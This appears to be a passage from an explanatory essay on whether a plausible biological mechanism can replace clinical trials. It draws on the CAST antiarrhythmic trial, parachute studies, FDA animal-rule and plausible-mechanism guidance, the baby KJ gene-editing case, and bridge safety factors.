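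Howick describes a 1987 study of hormone therapy after the menopause, which compared 2,656 women who took oestrogen with 3,437 who did not. The women on oestrogen had lower death rates from everything except cancer. There was also a plausible mechanism, since oestrogen seemed to lower blood fats, widen blood vessels and make clots less likely. But the women who did not take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide. Oestrogen could hardly explain that, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. In a large trial published in 2002, researchers assigned hormones at random, and the women who took them had more heart disease, strokes and breast cancer. Some doctors still think that hormones protect the hearts of women in their fifties, but Howick considers the trial enough to show probable harm in women over 60. For these older women, the mechanism and the earlier comparisons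 were both misleading, even though they supported each other.

Blinding patients and doctors to who is getting the drug limits the effect of their expectations. Patients who believe they are getting a good drug often report feeling better, and doctors who believe in it may look after patients on the drug more closely or rate their symptoms as milder. Blinding matters less when the outcome is death, which leaves little room for judgement. The people enrolling patients must also be unable to predict the next assignment, or they could steer healthier patients towards the drug.

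Researchers fix the hypothesis in advance because anyone who measures enough outcomes will find a difference somewhere. If a useless treatment has a 5% chance of looking effective on any one outcome, it has a 64% chance of looking effective on at least one of 20 independent outcomes. In a study from 2000 that Howick discusses, a researcher randomly divided 3,393 people who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996 into groups, and had someone pray for one group years after they had left. Death rates were similar, but the prayed-for group had spent significantly less time in hospital and had shorter fevers. Howick notes that it is unclear whether the researcher had chosen these two outcomes beforehand.

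The number of patients depends on how small an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. If they expect a death rate of p₁ without the drug and p₂ with it, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the drug does nothing. To detect a fall in deaths from 20% to 15%, researchers need about 900 patients in each group, and for a fall to 17.5% they need about 3,800. If a much smaller trial finds no difference, that hardly shows the drug to be useless, because such a trial is not a severe test and would probably have missed a real benefit.

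### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and its electrical system. Many survivors then have ventricular extra beats, in which the heart's main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. These beats can lead to ventricular fibrillation, in which chaotic electrical activity stops the heart from pumping and the patient soon dies unless given an electric shock.

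In the early 1980s, about 8 to 15% of people who had recovered from a heart attack died within the next year, and about half of those deaths were sudden. Doctors knew that patients with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives. Doctors could confirm that a drug suppressed the extra beats by recording a patient's heartbeat for a day.

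The extra beats were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters, in this case survival. Surrogates are popular because they make trials faster and cheaper. Counting extra beats takes a few patients and a few days, whereas a trial that counts deaths may need thousands of patients and several years.

Some experts doubted this surrogate from the start. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) recounts the history as the philosopher Bennett Holman reconstructed it. Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the theory that extra beats lead to sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug companies held a conference to decide whether new drugs had to reduce deaths or only extra beats. According to Holman, most speakers favoured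 the industry's position, and the chairman, who had company support, cut off critical discussion. The FDA accepted the surrogate, although several of its members acknowledged that suppressing the beats did not guarantee any benefit to patients.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, finally tested whether the drugs reduced deaths. From 1987, doctors at 27 centres enrolled people who had survived a heart attack within the past two years, had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and had few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. According to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary from NHLBI, the American heart institute that sponsored the trial, only patients whose extra beats then fell by at least 80% entered the randomized part. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives their number as 1,727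 out of 2,309. The investigators randomly assigned each of them to the drug or a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already responded to a drug as the theory required.

In April 1989, the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial because too many patients on the drugs were dying. In the final count, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarises, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo:

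| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, which is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. If the drugs had made no difference, we would expect about 45 of the 89 deaths in the drug group, with a standard deviation of less than 5. The actual number was about four standard deviations higher. The investigators kept testing moricizine against placebo until 1991, when they stopped that part of the trial too because of excess deaths.

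Doctors would have struggled to notice this danger in ordinary practice. A doctor who gave one of the two drugs to 21 such patients, all already at risk, would have seen one or two die within ten months, compared with one or none without the drugs. The survivors gave no warning either, since patients on the drugs had about as many fainting fits and repeat heart attacks as patients on placebo. Pratt and Moye (1990) note in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that drug company data on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of the problem.

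Estimates of how many people these drugs killed in the United States are rough. *Reporting bias in medical research* quotes a book whose author claimed that they killed more Americans than died in combat in Vietnam, while Howick cites an estimate that they did so every year.

Sensible Medicine's *Publication Bias and Therapeutic Fashion* describes an earlier warning from a small trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, in Nottingham in 1980. The drug suppressed irregular beats, but nine of the 48 patients who took it died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. If the drug had made no difference, nine or more of the ten deaths would have occurred in the drug group less than 1% of the time. The researchers still attributed the result to chance, partly because they had designed the trial to study heartbeats, not deaths. Several journals rejected their paper, and it wasn't published until after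 CAST. The rule against relying on unplanned outcomes is good protection against results like those of the prayer study, but here it helped the researchers dismiss what was probably a real danger.

### Where the argument for the drugs failed

The argument needed four premises:

1. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra beats die suddenly more often than other patients.
2. The extra beats help to cause these deaths, so suppressing them would prevent some.
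3. The drugs suppress extra beats.
4. The drugs do not cause more deaths in some other way than they prevent by suppressing the beats.

Doctors had good evidence that extra heartbeats were associated with sudden death, and CAST enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. The false premise was that suppressing these beats would prevent deaths. The drugs killed patients in some other way, and most of the excess deaths were from irregular heartbeats, the kind of death doctors were trying to prevent.

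CAST could not settle whether the extra beats cause any deaths. The beats may only be a sign of a damaged heart, or suppressing them may have saved a few patients while the drugs killed many more.

In 1991 the investigators did not know why the drugs were so dangerous. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* suggests that the drugs interact badly with a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in patients whose heart attack had left no Q wave, a mark on the heart's electrical trace, and by 1.7 in patients whose attack had left one. This comparison is weak evidence because the subgroups had so few deaths. But the explanation also fits the number of patients who died of shock after a new heart attack, which was 11 on the drugs and three on placebo.

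Philosophers disagree about what this case shows. Howick takes it as a warning against relying on mechanisms. Holman replies that it is a poor test of mechanistic evidence, because experts never agreed about this mechanism and the companies made it look more certain than it was, which Leefmann calls "manufactured certainty". Holman has a point, since doctors who followed Lown's more careful version of the theory would have given the drugs to far fewer people. But Lown warned only that most patients did not need the drugs. It took a randomized trial to discover that the drugs more than doubled their risk of dying.

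### How often a plausible mechanism leads to a useful treatment

One case can't show how reliable mechanisms are in general. Three kinds of statistics help, though each has serious problems of selection.

*Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) reports that only about 10% of the drugs that companies begin to test in humans ever win approval. Companies rarely pay for human trials without a plausible mechanism and encouraging laboratory results, so even drugs with both usually fail to win approval. Some of the failed drugs may have had the right mechanism, since a drug can work as expected and still have intolerable side effects, or a company may abandon it for commercial reasons, as happened with lorcainide. Approval doesn't prove that the mechanism was right either, because the FDA was willing to approve heart drugs solely because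 they suppressed extra heartbeats. The mechanisms are still informative, because a 10% success rate is probably far better than companies would achieve by testing chemicals at random.

Researchers have also counted medical reversals, trials that find an established practice no better than doing less or using an older treatment. *A decade of reversal* (2013) covers ten years of one leading journal. Of 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) reversed it, 138 (38%) supported it and the rest were inconclusive. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) examined 3,017 randomized trials. Of the 1,644 that tested established practices, 396 (24%) were reversals. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* counts 64 reversals (13%) among 495 trials of established practices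 in cancer journals.

Some of the reversed practices had very convincing mechanisms. For example, paramedics get tired when they press on a patient's chest to keep blood flowing after the heart stops, and their compressions become slower and shallower, whereas a machine doesn't tire. But in a trial that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe, only 3.1% of patients treated with the machine left hospital with good brain function, compared with 7.5% of those treated by hand.

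These reversal rates probably exaggerate how much of medicine is useless. Researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, and journals may prefer surprising results. Some of the reversals may also be mistaken, because a trial can miss a real benefit. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found that systematic reviews, which combine the available studies on a question, confirmed 209 of their 396 reversals. For the others, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist. Many of the practices also had support from observational comparisons, as hormone therapy did, so the figures don't measure how often reasoning from mechanism alone fails.

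The most direct evidence about mechanisms comes from genetics. If people who inherit a less active version of a gene rarely get a certain disease, that is a reason to expect a drug that blocks the gene's product to help. This evidence is better than an ordinary observational comparison because parents pass on one version or another largely by chance, much as a trial assigns treatments at random.

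*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) examined 29,476 pairings of a drug target (usually a protein) with a disease, and found that 7.3% had genetic support. Those with support were 2.6 times as likely as the others to get from the first human trials to the market. The figure was 3.7 for genes known to cause inherited disorders, where there is less doubt about which gene is responsible. Better evidence for a mechanism therefore seems to make success more likely.

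Most drugs with genetic support still fail. If 10% of all drugs succeed and genetic support makes success 2.6 times as likely, then about 23% of drugs with genetic support succeed, compared with about 9% of those without it. Minikel and colleagues also warn that few disease genes lead to drugs. Before 2020, geneticists had statistically linked 217 genes to type 2 diabetes. Among those that lacked stronger genetic evidence from inherited forms of the disease, only one became the target of an approved diabetes drug.

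Selection is a problem here too, because researchers discovered most of the genetic support only after companies had begun developing the drugs. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* therefore cautions that it is unclear how much a company would gain by choosing targets with genetic support. King and colleagues partly address this concern with their finding that the advantage also holds for later successes when the evidence comes from inherited disorders.

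Evidence about a drug's mechanism and evidence from trials are most useful together, as Bayes' theorem shows. Suppose that a drug with an ordinary mechanism has a 10% chance of working, and that a trial gives a favourable result for 80% of drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't. A favourable trial then raises the drug's chance of working to 78%. If genetic evidence had already raised that chance to 23%, the same trial result would raise it to 91%. But before the trial, even the drug with genetic support has a 77% chance of not working.

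### The evidence hierarchy and Howick's conditions

Supporters of evidence-based medicine, a movement that began in the early 1990s, rank types of evidence. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* describes a typical ranking, in which randomized trials and systematic reviews of them come first, followed by observational studies of people, then animal and laboratory research, and finally theories and expert opinion. Mechanistic reasoning usually falls near the bottom, and Howick notes that one of the most influential rankings leaves it out.

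The philosopher Miriam Solomon, quoted in *Reinforced reasoning in medicine*, defends this low rank by pointing out that countless treatments make scientific sense, and sometimes work in animals, but fail in humans. The movement's founders were not hostile to mechanisms, however. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* quotes a statement in which they denied only that a rationale based on how the body works is "sufficient grounds" for clinical decisions.

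Some critics want medicine to give more weight to mechanisms. The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argue that a causal claim in medicine needs both evidence that the treatment makes a difference and evidence of a mechanism that explains how. Without evidence of a mechanism, a correlation may be spurious, like the one between stork numbers and birth rates.

Howick disagrees that a treatment also needs evidence of a mechanism. Doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't fully understand general anaesthesia. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis showed by comparison that antiseptic procedures reduced deadly fevers among new mothers. Other doctors rejected his results, arguably because no germ theory yet existed to explain them, and many women died as a result. Williamson answers that he requires only evidence that some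 mechanism exists, which a trial itself could supply. Howick replies that if a good trial can show both that a treatment works and that a mechanism exists, then the trial is enough.

On the other hand, Howick thinks the hierarchy is unfair to good mechanistic reasoning. *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (2010) compares it to trials: nobody puts much trust in a small, unblinded trial, but that is no reason to distrust all trials. Howick sets two conditions that mechanistic reasoning must meet before it can support a treatment:

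- **The chain is complete.** Researchers have identified the mechanisms that link the treatment to an outcome patients care about, and have established how each one behaves when someone intervenes on it.
- **The reasoning allows for complexity.** It takes into account that mechanisms in the body work only with some probability, and that the same treatment may set off others with the opposite effect.

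Few arguments in medicine meet both requirements. The body's chemistry is so complicated that a chart of metabolism Howick discusses needs 49 explanatory notes, some of which mark a step as unknown. He also cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. The argument for the heart drugs failed both, because nobody had established that suppressing extra beats would prevent deaths, and few doctors had taken into account that the drugs might cause deaths.

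Howick's example of an argument that passes concerns large goitres, swellings of the thyroid gland that can press on the windpipe and make breathing difficult. Studies had already shown that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe. A smaller goitre obstructs the windpipe less, so the patient should breathe more easily once the short-term swelling from the treatment goes down. Researchers ran a trial anyway and found that patients did breathe better. Howick questions whether it was ethical to run a trial when the result was so predictable.

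The goitre argument is strong partly because earlier studies had tested whether the treatment shrank the goitre and had looked for serious side effects. Theory was needed only for the last step, that air flows more easily through a wider pipe, which depends on simple mechanics and hardly at all on the body's chemistry. Without such studies, Howick's conditions are hard to apply, because researchers can't easily tell whether they understand a mechanism completely. Many cardiologists in the 1980s thought they knew enough about extra heartbeats, but the drugs killed patients through an effect the cardiologists hadn't accounted for.

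## When medicine accepts a known mechanism in place of a trial

Nobody needs a randomized trial to know that a parachute helps someone who falls out of an aeroplane. Gordon Smith and Jill Pell made this point in a satirical 2003 paper, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*. They searched the medical literature for randomized trials of parachutes, found none, and suggested that the most radical supporters of evidence-based medicine should volunteer for one. Doctors have cited the paper ever since to argue that some treatments are too obviously useful to need a trial.

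But trust in parachutes also rests on observation. People have seen the results of many falls with and without them. Hardly anyone survives a fall of several kilometres without a parachute, while fewer than one skydive in 100,000 ends in death. Manufacturers also drop-test new designs. This evidence lacks only random assignment, which doesn't matter here because the difference in survival is so large. Confounding can make a useless drug look effective, but differences in people's health couldn't explain a gap between near-certain death and near-certain survival.

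### What makes a treatment a parachute

A treatment has to meet three conditions to be like a parachute:

- **The outcome without it is nearly certain.** Anyone can then tell what would have happened to the patient, so there is no need for a control group.
- **The effect is large.** Paul Glasziou and colleagues suggested in 2007, in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, that confounding is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in outcomes.
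- **The causal chain is short and complete.** A parachute increases air resistance, so the person lands more slowly and the impact does less damage. No step depends on the body's chemistry.

The first two conditions let people learn from observation without a trial. The third lets them expect the same result with a new parachute or a new jumper.

Insulin came close to meeting all three. Before 1922, children with type 1 diabetes nearly always died, often within a year or two. That January, doctors in Toronto injected a pancreatic extract into Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old who was dying of the disease. The first extract did little except cause an abscess. Twelve days later they tried a purer one, and his blood sugar fell to nearly normal within a day. No one needed a control group to see that the second extract worked. But the theory that he lacked something the pancreas makes was the same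 for both extracts, so the doctors had to try them on a patient to find out which would help.

Treatments that doctors compare to parachutes are rarely as effective as parachutes. For their 2018 study *Most medical practices are not parachutes*, Hayes and colleagues examined 822 articles that cited Smith and Pell's satirical parachute paper and found 35 that compared a medical practice to a parachute. Researchers had run or begun randomized trials of 22 of these practices, and the trials showed a clear benefit for only six. Even the most effective of the six reduced the risk of a bad outcome by only about 31 percentage points, whereas a parachute reduces it by nearly 100. The 35 practices aren't a representative sample of medicine, since authors probably make the comparison when others doubt the practice, but they do show that a doctor's sense that a treatment obviously works is unreliable.

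In 2018 Robert Yeh and colleagues ran the trial that Smith and Pell had proposed. They randomly gave 23 volunteers either a parachute or an empty backpack and had them jump from a parked aircraft, with an average drop of 0.6 metres. Nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury. The researchers had also approached passengers on ordinary flights, but only people at no real risk took part. The result was correct for those volunteers, but it would be deadly to apply it to a jump from 9,000 metres.

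### Correlation and mechanism together

In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), Russo and Williamson proposed that a causal claim normally needs evidence of both a mechanism and a correlation that still holds among people who are alike in other relevant ways. Parachutes also fit this thesis. On this account, they don't need a trial because the evidence of both kinds is already overwhelming.

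Smoking is a possible counterexample. By the mid-1950s, large studies had found that heavy smokers died of lung cancer many times more often than non-smokers. Many scientists concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, though nobody could explain how smoke makes a cell cancerous. But Williamson asks only for evidence that some mechanism exists. Researchers already had such evidence, because they had produced tumours in mice by painting tobacco tar on the animals' skin.

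On this reading of the thesis, people who already have a strong correlation need little more evidence, but people who have only a mechanism also need evidence from observation that the treatment makes a difference to patients. That evidence doesn't have to come from a randomized trial.

### Applying a trial's result to new patients

The parked aircraft illustrates the problem of external validity, which is whether a result holds outside the people or conditions studied. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues, in *Are RCTs the Gold Standard?* (2007) and later work, that trials can't solve this problem on their own. A good trial establishes that a treatment worked, on average, for the people who took part. To predict that it will work for someone else, a doctor must also make two assumptions that the trial doesn't establish: that the treatment can act in the same way in that patient, and that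 the patient has whatever else the treatment needs to work.

Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points in patients who have a certain enzyme and raises it by 4 points in everyone else. If a share s of the patients have the enzyme, the average benefit in percentage points is

10s − 4(1 − s) = 14s − 4

In a trial where 60% of patients have the enzyme, the drug saves 4.4 lives per 100 patients, but in a hospital where only 20% have it, the drug causes 1.2 extra deaths per 100. If nobody knows that the enzyme matters, even a perfect trial with a million patients would show only the benefit of 4.4 lives per 100, and the hospital's doctors would have no warning of the harm.

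Cartwright's best-known example comes from schools. In a randomized trial in Tennessee in the 1980s, children learned more in smaller classes. California cut class sizes across the state in 1996, but the results were disappointing. The state needed thousands more teachers and classrooms and didn't have enough good ones.

Doctors who rely on trials can apply a result to a new patient unless there is a compelling reason to think the patient is different from those in the trial. This is often sensible, and researchers can also run trials on more varied patients. But a doctor needs some knowledge of how the body works to recognise a compelling reason, and no trial can enrol future patients. So even medicine based on trials needs theory to extend results from the people researchers have observed to people they haven't.

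### The animal rule and accelerated approval

Since 1962, American law has required companies to use "adequate and well-controlled investigations", normally trials in patients, to show that a drug works. There are two long-standing ways to relax this requirement.

The first is for drugs against nerve gas, anthrax and similar threats, since nobody can ethically poison volunteers to test an antidote. Under the animal rule of 2002, the FDA can approve such a drug based on animal studies if four conditions hold:

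1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the poison or germ causes harm and how the drug prevents it.
2. The drug works in more than one species expected to respond as humans do, or in one species that is an especially well-understood model.
3. The animal studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people want, usually survival.
4. Researchers know enough about how the drug behaves in animals and humans to choose an effective human dose.

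This is probably the furthest that drug regulators go in trusting theory about whether a drug works. Companies must still test the drug's safety in people.

The smallpox drug tecovirimat shows how uncertain the step from animals to humans can be. The FDA approved it under the animal rule in 2018, after it had saved most of the monkeys that researchers infected with the virus that causes mpox, a relative of smallpox. Many doctors hoped it would also help humans with mpox, but in a later randomized trial of 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of Congo, it did not clear their sores faster than a placebo. This doesn't refute the claim about smallpox. The monkeys had received lethal doses of virus, whereas few of the human patients died with or without the drug, so the trial could hardly have detected a large effect on survival.

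The second route is accelerated approval, which the FDA created in 1992, largely in response to AIDS. It allows a company to sell a drug for a serious disease after a trial shows an effect on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must later confirm that benefit. Because the company still has to observe patients, theory is needed only to infer the outcome that matters from the surrogate. That inference failed with the drugs for extra heartbeats.

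In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff studied 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up. Only 20 (43%) had been shown in a confirmatory trial to lengthen patients' lives or improve their quality of life. Some of the others may still help, because a trial can miss a benefit or measure something else. Confirmatory trials can also take years. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

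### Baby KJ and the plausible mechanism framework

Both routes require enough patients, or at least enough animals, for an ordinary study, but some genetic mutations occur in only one known person. KJ Muldoon was born in 2024 with a severe deficiency of CPS1, an enzyme the liver needs to dispose of ammonia. Even with prompt treatment, about half of babies who fall ill with the disease as newborns die in early infancy, according to *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism*.

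His doctors in Philadelphia used a base editor, a molecular tool that changes a single letter of DNA. Tiny fat particles brought his liver the instructions for making the editor and a guide RNA, a short molecule that directs the editor to the right place in the genome. *Advances in CRISPR Base Editing* reports that the team went from diagnosis to treatment in about seven months, including tests on cells, mice and monkeys.

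In November 2025 Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for biological products, presented KJ's case as a model for a new approach, as BioSpace's *New FDA draft guidance doubles down on expediting approvals* describes. Draft guidance followed in February 2026, in FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). It has five criteria, most of which KJ's case meets:

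| Criterion | Baby KJ |
|---|---|
| A specific abnormality that clearly leads to the disease | One wrong letter that cuts the CPS1 gene's instructions short |
| A therapy that targets this cause or something close to it | An editor designed to correct that letter |
| A well-understood course of the disease without the therapy | About half of affected newborns die in early infancy |
| Confirmation that the therapy reached or edited its target | Editing in cells and mice, but no liver sample from KJ, because taking one was too risky |
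| Improvement in the patient's health | More protein in his diet, half the dose of one kind of medicine, and no ammonia crisis during later viral infections |

KJ's liver enzymes rose temporarily after treatment, but he had no serious side effects. His improvement is encouraging, and the short causal chain makes it more convincing evidence that the treatment worked. If the missing enzyme causes the disease, restoring it should help.

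KJ's case is still weaker evidence than Leonard Thompson's. KJ was about seven months old at his first infusion and had already survived the most dangerous weeks, so his later survival is weaker support for the therapy than the 50% death rate suggests. His doctors also knew that he had received the therapy when they decided how much medicine he needed. Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas, who helped lead his treatment, still thinks that "formal clinical trials are needed" to find out whether such therapies are safe and effective, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (2026).

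### The clinical evidence that the framework still requires

Under the framework, FDA expects one adequate and well-controlled clinical study together with confirmatory evidence, so a plausible mechanism alone does not allow a company to sell a therapy, despite the framework's name. The confirmatory evidence can be about the mechanism, such as measurements showing that the therapy reached its target and that larger doses had larger effects.

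The clinical study can omit a randomized control group if the company explains why a randomized trial isn't feasible. The company should choose the outcomes and the analysis in advance and observe the patients for a period before treating them. It can then compare the treated patients with their own earlier condition and with the disease's natural history (its usual course without the therapy). If the effect is dramatic, quick and unlikely to have occurred by itself, general knowledge of the disease may be enough for comparison. Nearly the same conditions make it obvious that parachutes work. For diseases that get worse slowly, the FDA will probably want much better records of untreated patients.

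How much a few patients' results can show depends on the disease's natural history. Suppose three patients receive a therapy and all improve by a certain amount. If only 2% of untreated patients ever improve that much, the chance that all three would do so without a working therapy is 0.02³, or 1 in 125,000. If 40% do, the chance is 0.4³, or about 1 in 16. Three patients can be strong evidence in the first case but are almost useless as evidence in the second, however good the mechanism is.

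Patient groups objected that this requirement could exclude many of the people the framework is meant to help. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help*, they complained that "well-characterized natural history" is vague and may be too strict a standard for many rare diseases. RAPS's *Pharma industry wants clarity on plausible mechanism program* reports that the National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD) said the FDA has rejected natural history studies before, including some by the government's own National Institutes of Health. NORD also doubts that the approach can spread beyond a few highly specialised hospitals.

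The groups are right that the rarest mutations will usually have the poorest records. But the FDA can't drop the requirement, because without a control group, the disease's natural history is the only way to tell whether a patient would have improved without treatment. A clearer definition would help companies plan, but it wouldn't make the results from three patients with an unpredictable disease more informative.

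The framework also covers only therapies that target a known root cause of a severe disease with so few patients that a randomized trial usually isn't feasible. A company with a plausible theory of depression or heart disease couldn't use it. The draft discusses gene editing and RNA-based drugs in particular, though the FDA thinks the general ideas may apply to other individualized therapies.

Makary and Prasad left the FDA in spring 2026, as BioSpace's *Plug-and-play gene therapy* notes, and the framework is still a non-binding draft. Their successors have continued the work but are sometimes willing to accept less evidence. Makary and Prasad had wanted the company uniQure to run a new trial of its gene therapy for Huntington's disease, with a control group undergoing sham surgery. According to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies*,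 the FDA under Karim Mikhail, Prasad's successor, decided that the existing data were enough for a review, and uniQure applied for approval in September 2026. The company had compared its patients with patients outside the study. Huntington's disease gets worse over many years, and at different speeds in different people, so this comparison is much less reliable than it would be for a disease that kills most babies within weeks. Agreeing to review the data doesn't commit the FDA to approving the therapy, but the change shows how much depends on officials' judgement.

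### One trial plus a mechanism

For more ordinary drugs, the FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials, although since 1997 the law has allowed it to accept one with confirmatory evidence. In June 2026 the agency issued a revised draft on "substantial evidence", the legal standard for showing that a drug works. The draft counts evidence about a drug's mechanism as support for a single trial, in place of a second.

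Bayes' theorem can show how good that evidence would have to be. Suppose again that a trial gives a favourable result for 80% of drugs that work and 2.5% of those that don't. A favourable result then multiplies the odds that the drug works by 0.80/0.025, or 32. For a drug that starts with a 10% chance of working, the odds are 1 to 9:

| Evidence | Odds that the drug works | Probability |
|---|---|---|
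| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One favourable trial | 32 to 9 | 78% |
| Two favourable trials | 1,024 to 9 | 99% |
| One favourable trial plus typical genetic support | 86 to 9 | 91% |

Evidence about the mechanism would match a second trial only if it also multiplied the odds by 32, raising the drug's chance of working from 10% to 78% before anyone had taken it. The usual genetic support raises it to only about 23%. An estimate of 78% may be reasonable for a therapy that corrects the single mutation known to cause a disease and has been shown to reach its target, but it would be far too optimistic for most drugs.

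The calculation also assumes that the two trials' errors are independent. If both trials share a flaw, such as a misleading surrogate endpoint, the second adds less than the table suggests, and good evidence about the mechanism might be worth more. But a second trial by different researchers can reveal mistakes in the first that no study of the mechanism would detect.

### From one mutation to the next

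The FDA comes closest to accepting a mechanism in place of a trial when a company has already tested a nearly identical therapy. Patients with the same disease often have different mutations in the same gene. A company can treat them with the same editor and fat particles, changing only the guide RNA. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's biological products centre before Prasad, said in 2024 that companies couldn't go to the FDA separately for each of the genome's three billion letters.

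Under the February draft, a company could test a therapy on patients with some of the mutations, get it approved, and then add versions for mutations that were not in the study. For each new version, the FDA would want laboratory evidence that it edits the intended site in the genome, and a check for edits elsewhere.

A second draft, FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), followed on 27 October. Akin's *FDA Focuses On Individualized Gene Therapy Development* (2026) explains that a company would define in advance which parts of its therapy may vary and by how much. The FDA calls these limits an "individualized feature space". The company could usually add a new version within the limits without new clinical data, relying on laboratory tests of that version and clinical evidence for the earlier ones. It would need new clinical data if the link between laboratory results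 and patients' outcomes were not well understood or predictable for that version. Comments closed on 27 November, and this draft isn't binding either.

MichBio's *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing* points out that companies would still have to assess the risk of unintended edits for every combination of guide and editor. Editors sometimes act on sequences that differ from the target by a few letters, and these near matches are in different places for each guide, so precise edits with one guide are little evidence that the next will be equally precise. A guide typically matches about 20 letters of DNA. There are 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences of that length, and the human genome has about 6 billion places where one could start, counting both strands. If the letters were random, a second exact match would be very unlikely, but about 180 places would be within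 three letters of the target, because 32,551 sequences are that close. This is only a rough estimate because real DNA isn't random, and most of these places wouldn't be edited because they lack a short sequence that the editor needs next to its target.

Evidence about the fat particles, the editor and the benefit of restoring the enzyme carries over much better, because those parts of the causal chain stay the same. The plan therefore sensibly uses clinical results for what the versions share and laboratory tests for what differs. It depends on the assumption that a version which edits well in the laboratory will also work in patients, which companies can check against the versions they have already given to patients.

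The first person to receive a new version would be taking a drug that nobody had tried, just as the first driver over a new bridge relies on a structure that nobody has loaded. Even so, the company must first have treated other patients with nearly the same therapy, and the FDA can require it to keep collecting safety data after approval. Outside such cases, a well-understood mechanism can reduce the number of trials, their size or the need for a control group, but it seldom removes the need to observe patients.

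## Trusting an untested structure because its theory is well tested

Besides studying the record of earlier structures, bridge engineers can load a structure until it breaks, which gives them evidence that drug developers can't get from patients. Laboratories have done this to beams and girders, and engineers have tested whole bridges to collapse. *State-of-the-art on load testing of concrete bridges* (Lantsoght, van der Veen and colleagues, 2017) cites more than a dozen studies of such tests. Nobody can do this to a new bridge and then open it, so its builders have to infer its strength from what happened to other structures.

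Some countries still want a check on the inference. According to Lantsoght and colleagues, France requires a load test of every new bridge, including footbridges, and the bridge's response may not exceed 1.5 times the calculated value. The test can show that the calculation is wrong, but not how much the bridge will bear, because the load is only as heavy as traffic the bridge should meet between once a week and once a year.

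### How a safety factor absorbs error

A safety factor is the ratio between the load that a part can carry and the largest load that engineers expect it to carry. Suppose a steel rod must hold up 400 kilonewtons (kN) of the bridge's own weight and up to 300 kN of traffic, or 700 kN in all, roughly the weight of 70 tonnes. Caltrans' *Bridge Design Specifications* (2024) gives 1.82 as the traditional American factor for steel in tension, so the rod needs a capacity of

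700 × 1.82 = 1,274 kN

If the steel starts to stretch permanently at 350 newtons per square millimetre, the rod needs a cross-section of 1,274,000/350, or 3,640 square millimetres. A square rod about 6 centimetres thick is enough. The table adds one error after another:

| What goes wrong | Load (kN) | Capacity (kN) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 700 | 1,274 |
| Traffic is 40% heavier than expected | 820 | 1,274 |
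| The bridge is also 10% heavier | 860 | 1,274 |
| The steel is also 15% weaker | 860 | 1,083 |
| The true force is also 25% above the calculated one | 1,075 | 1,083 |

The rod just survives all four errors together.

Newer American rules use separate factors, because engineers can predict a bridge's weight better than its traffic. They multiply the weight of the main components by 1.25 and the traffic by 1.75, which gives 1,025 kN for this rod before a further allowance for weak material. The people who wrote these rules chose the factors to reach a target for the reliability index,

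β = (R − Q) / √(σ_R² + σ_Q²)

where R is the average strength of such parts, Q is the average of the heaviest loads they will meet, and the two σ's are the standard deviations. If rods like this one have an average strength of 1,400 kN with a standard deviation of 140, and the heaviest load averages 750 kN with a standard deviation of 120, then β is 650/184, or about 3.5. With normal distributions, about 2 rods in 10,000 would fail.

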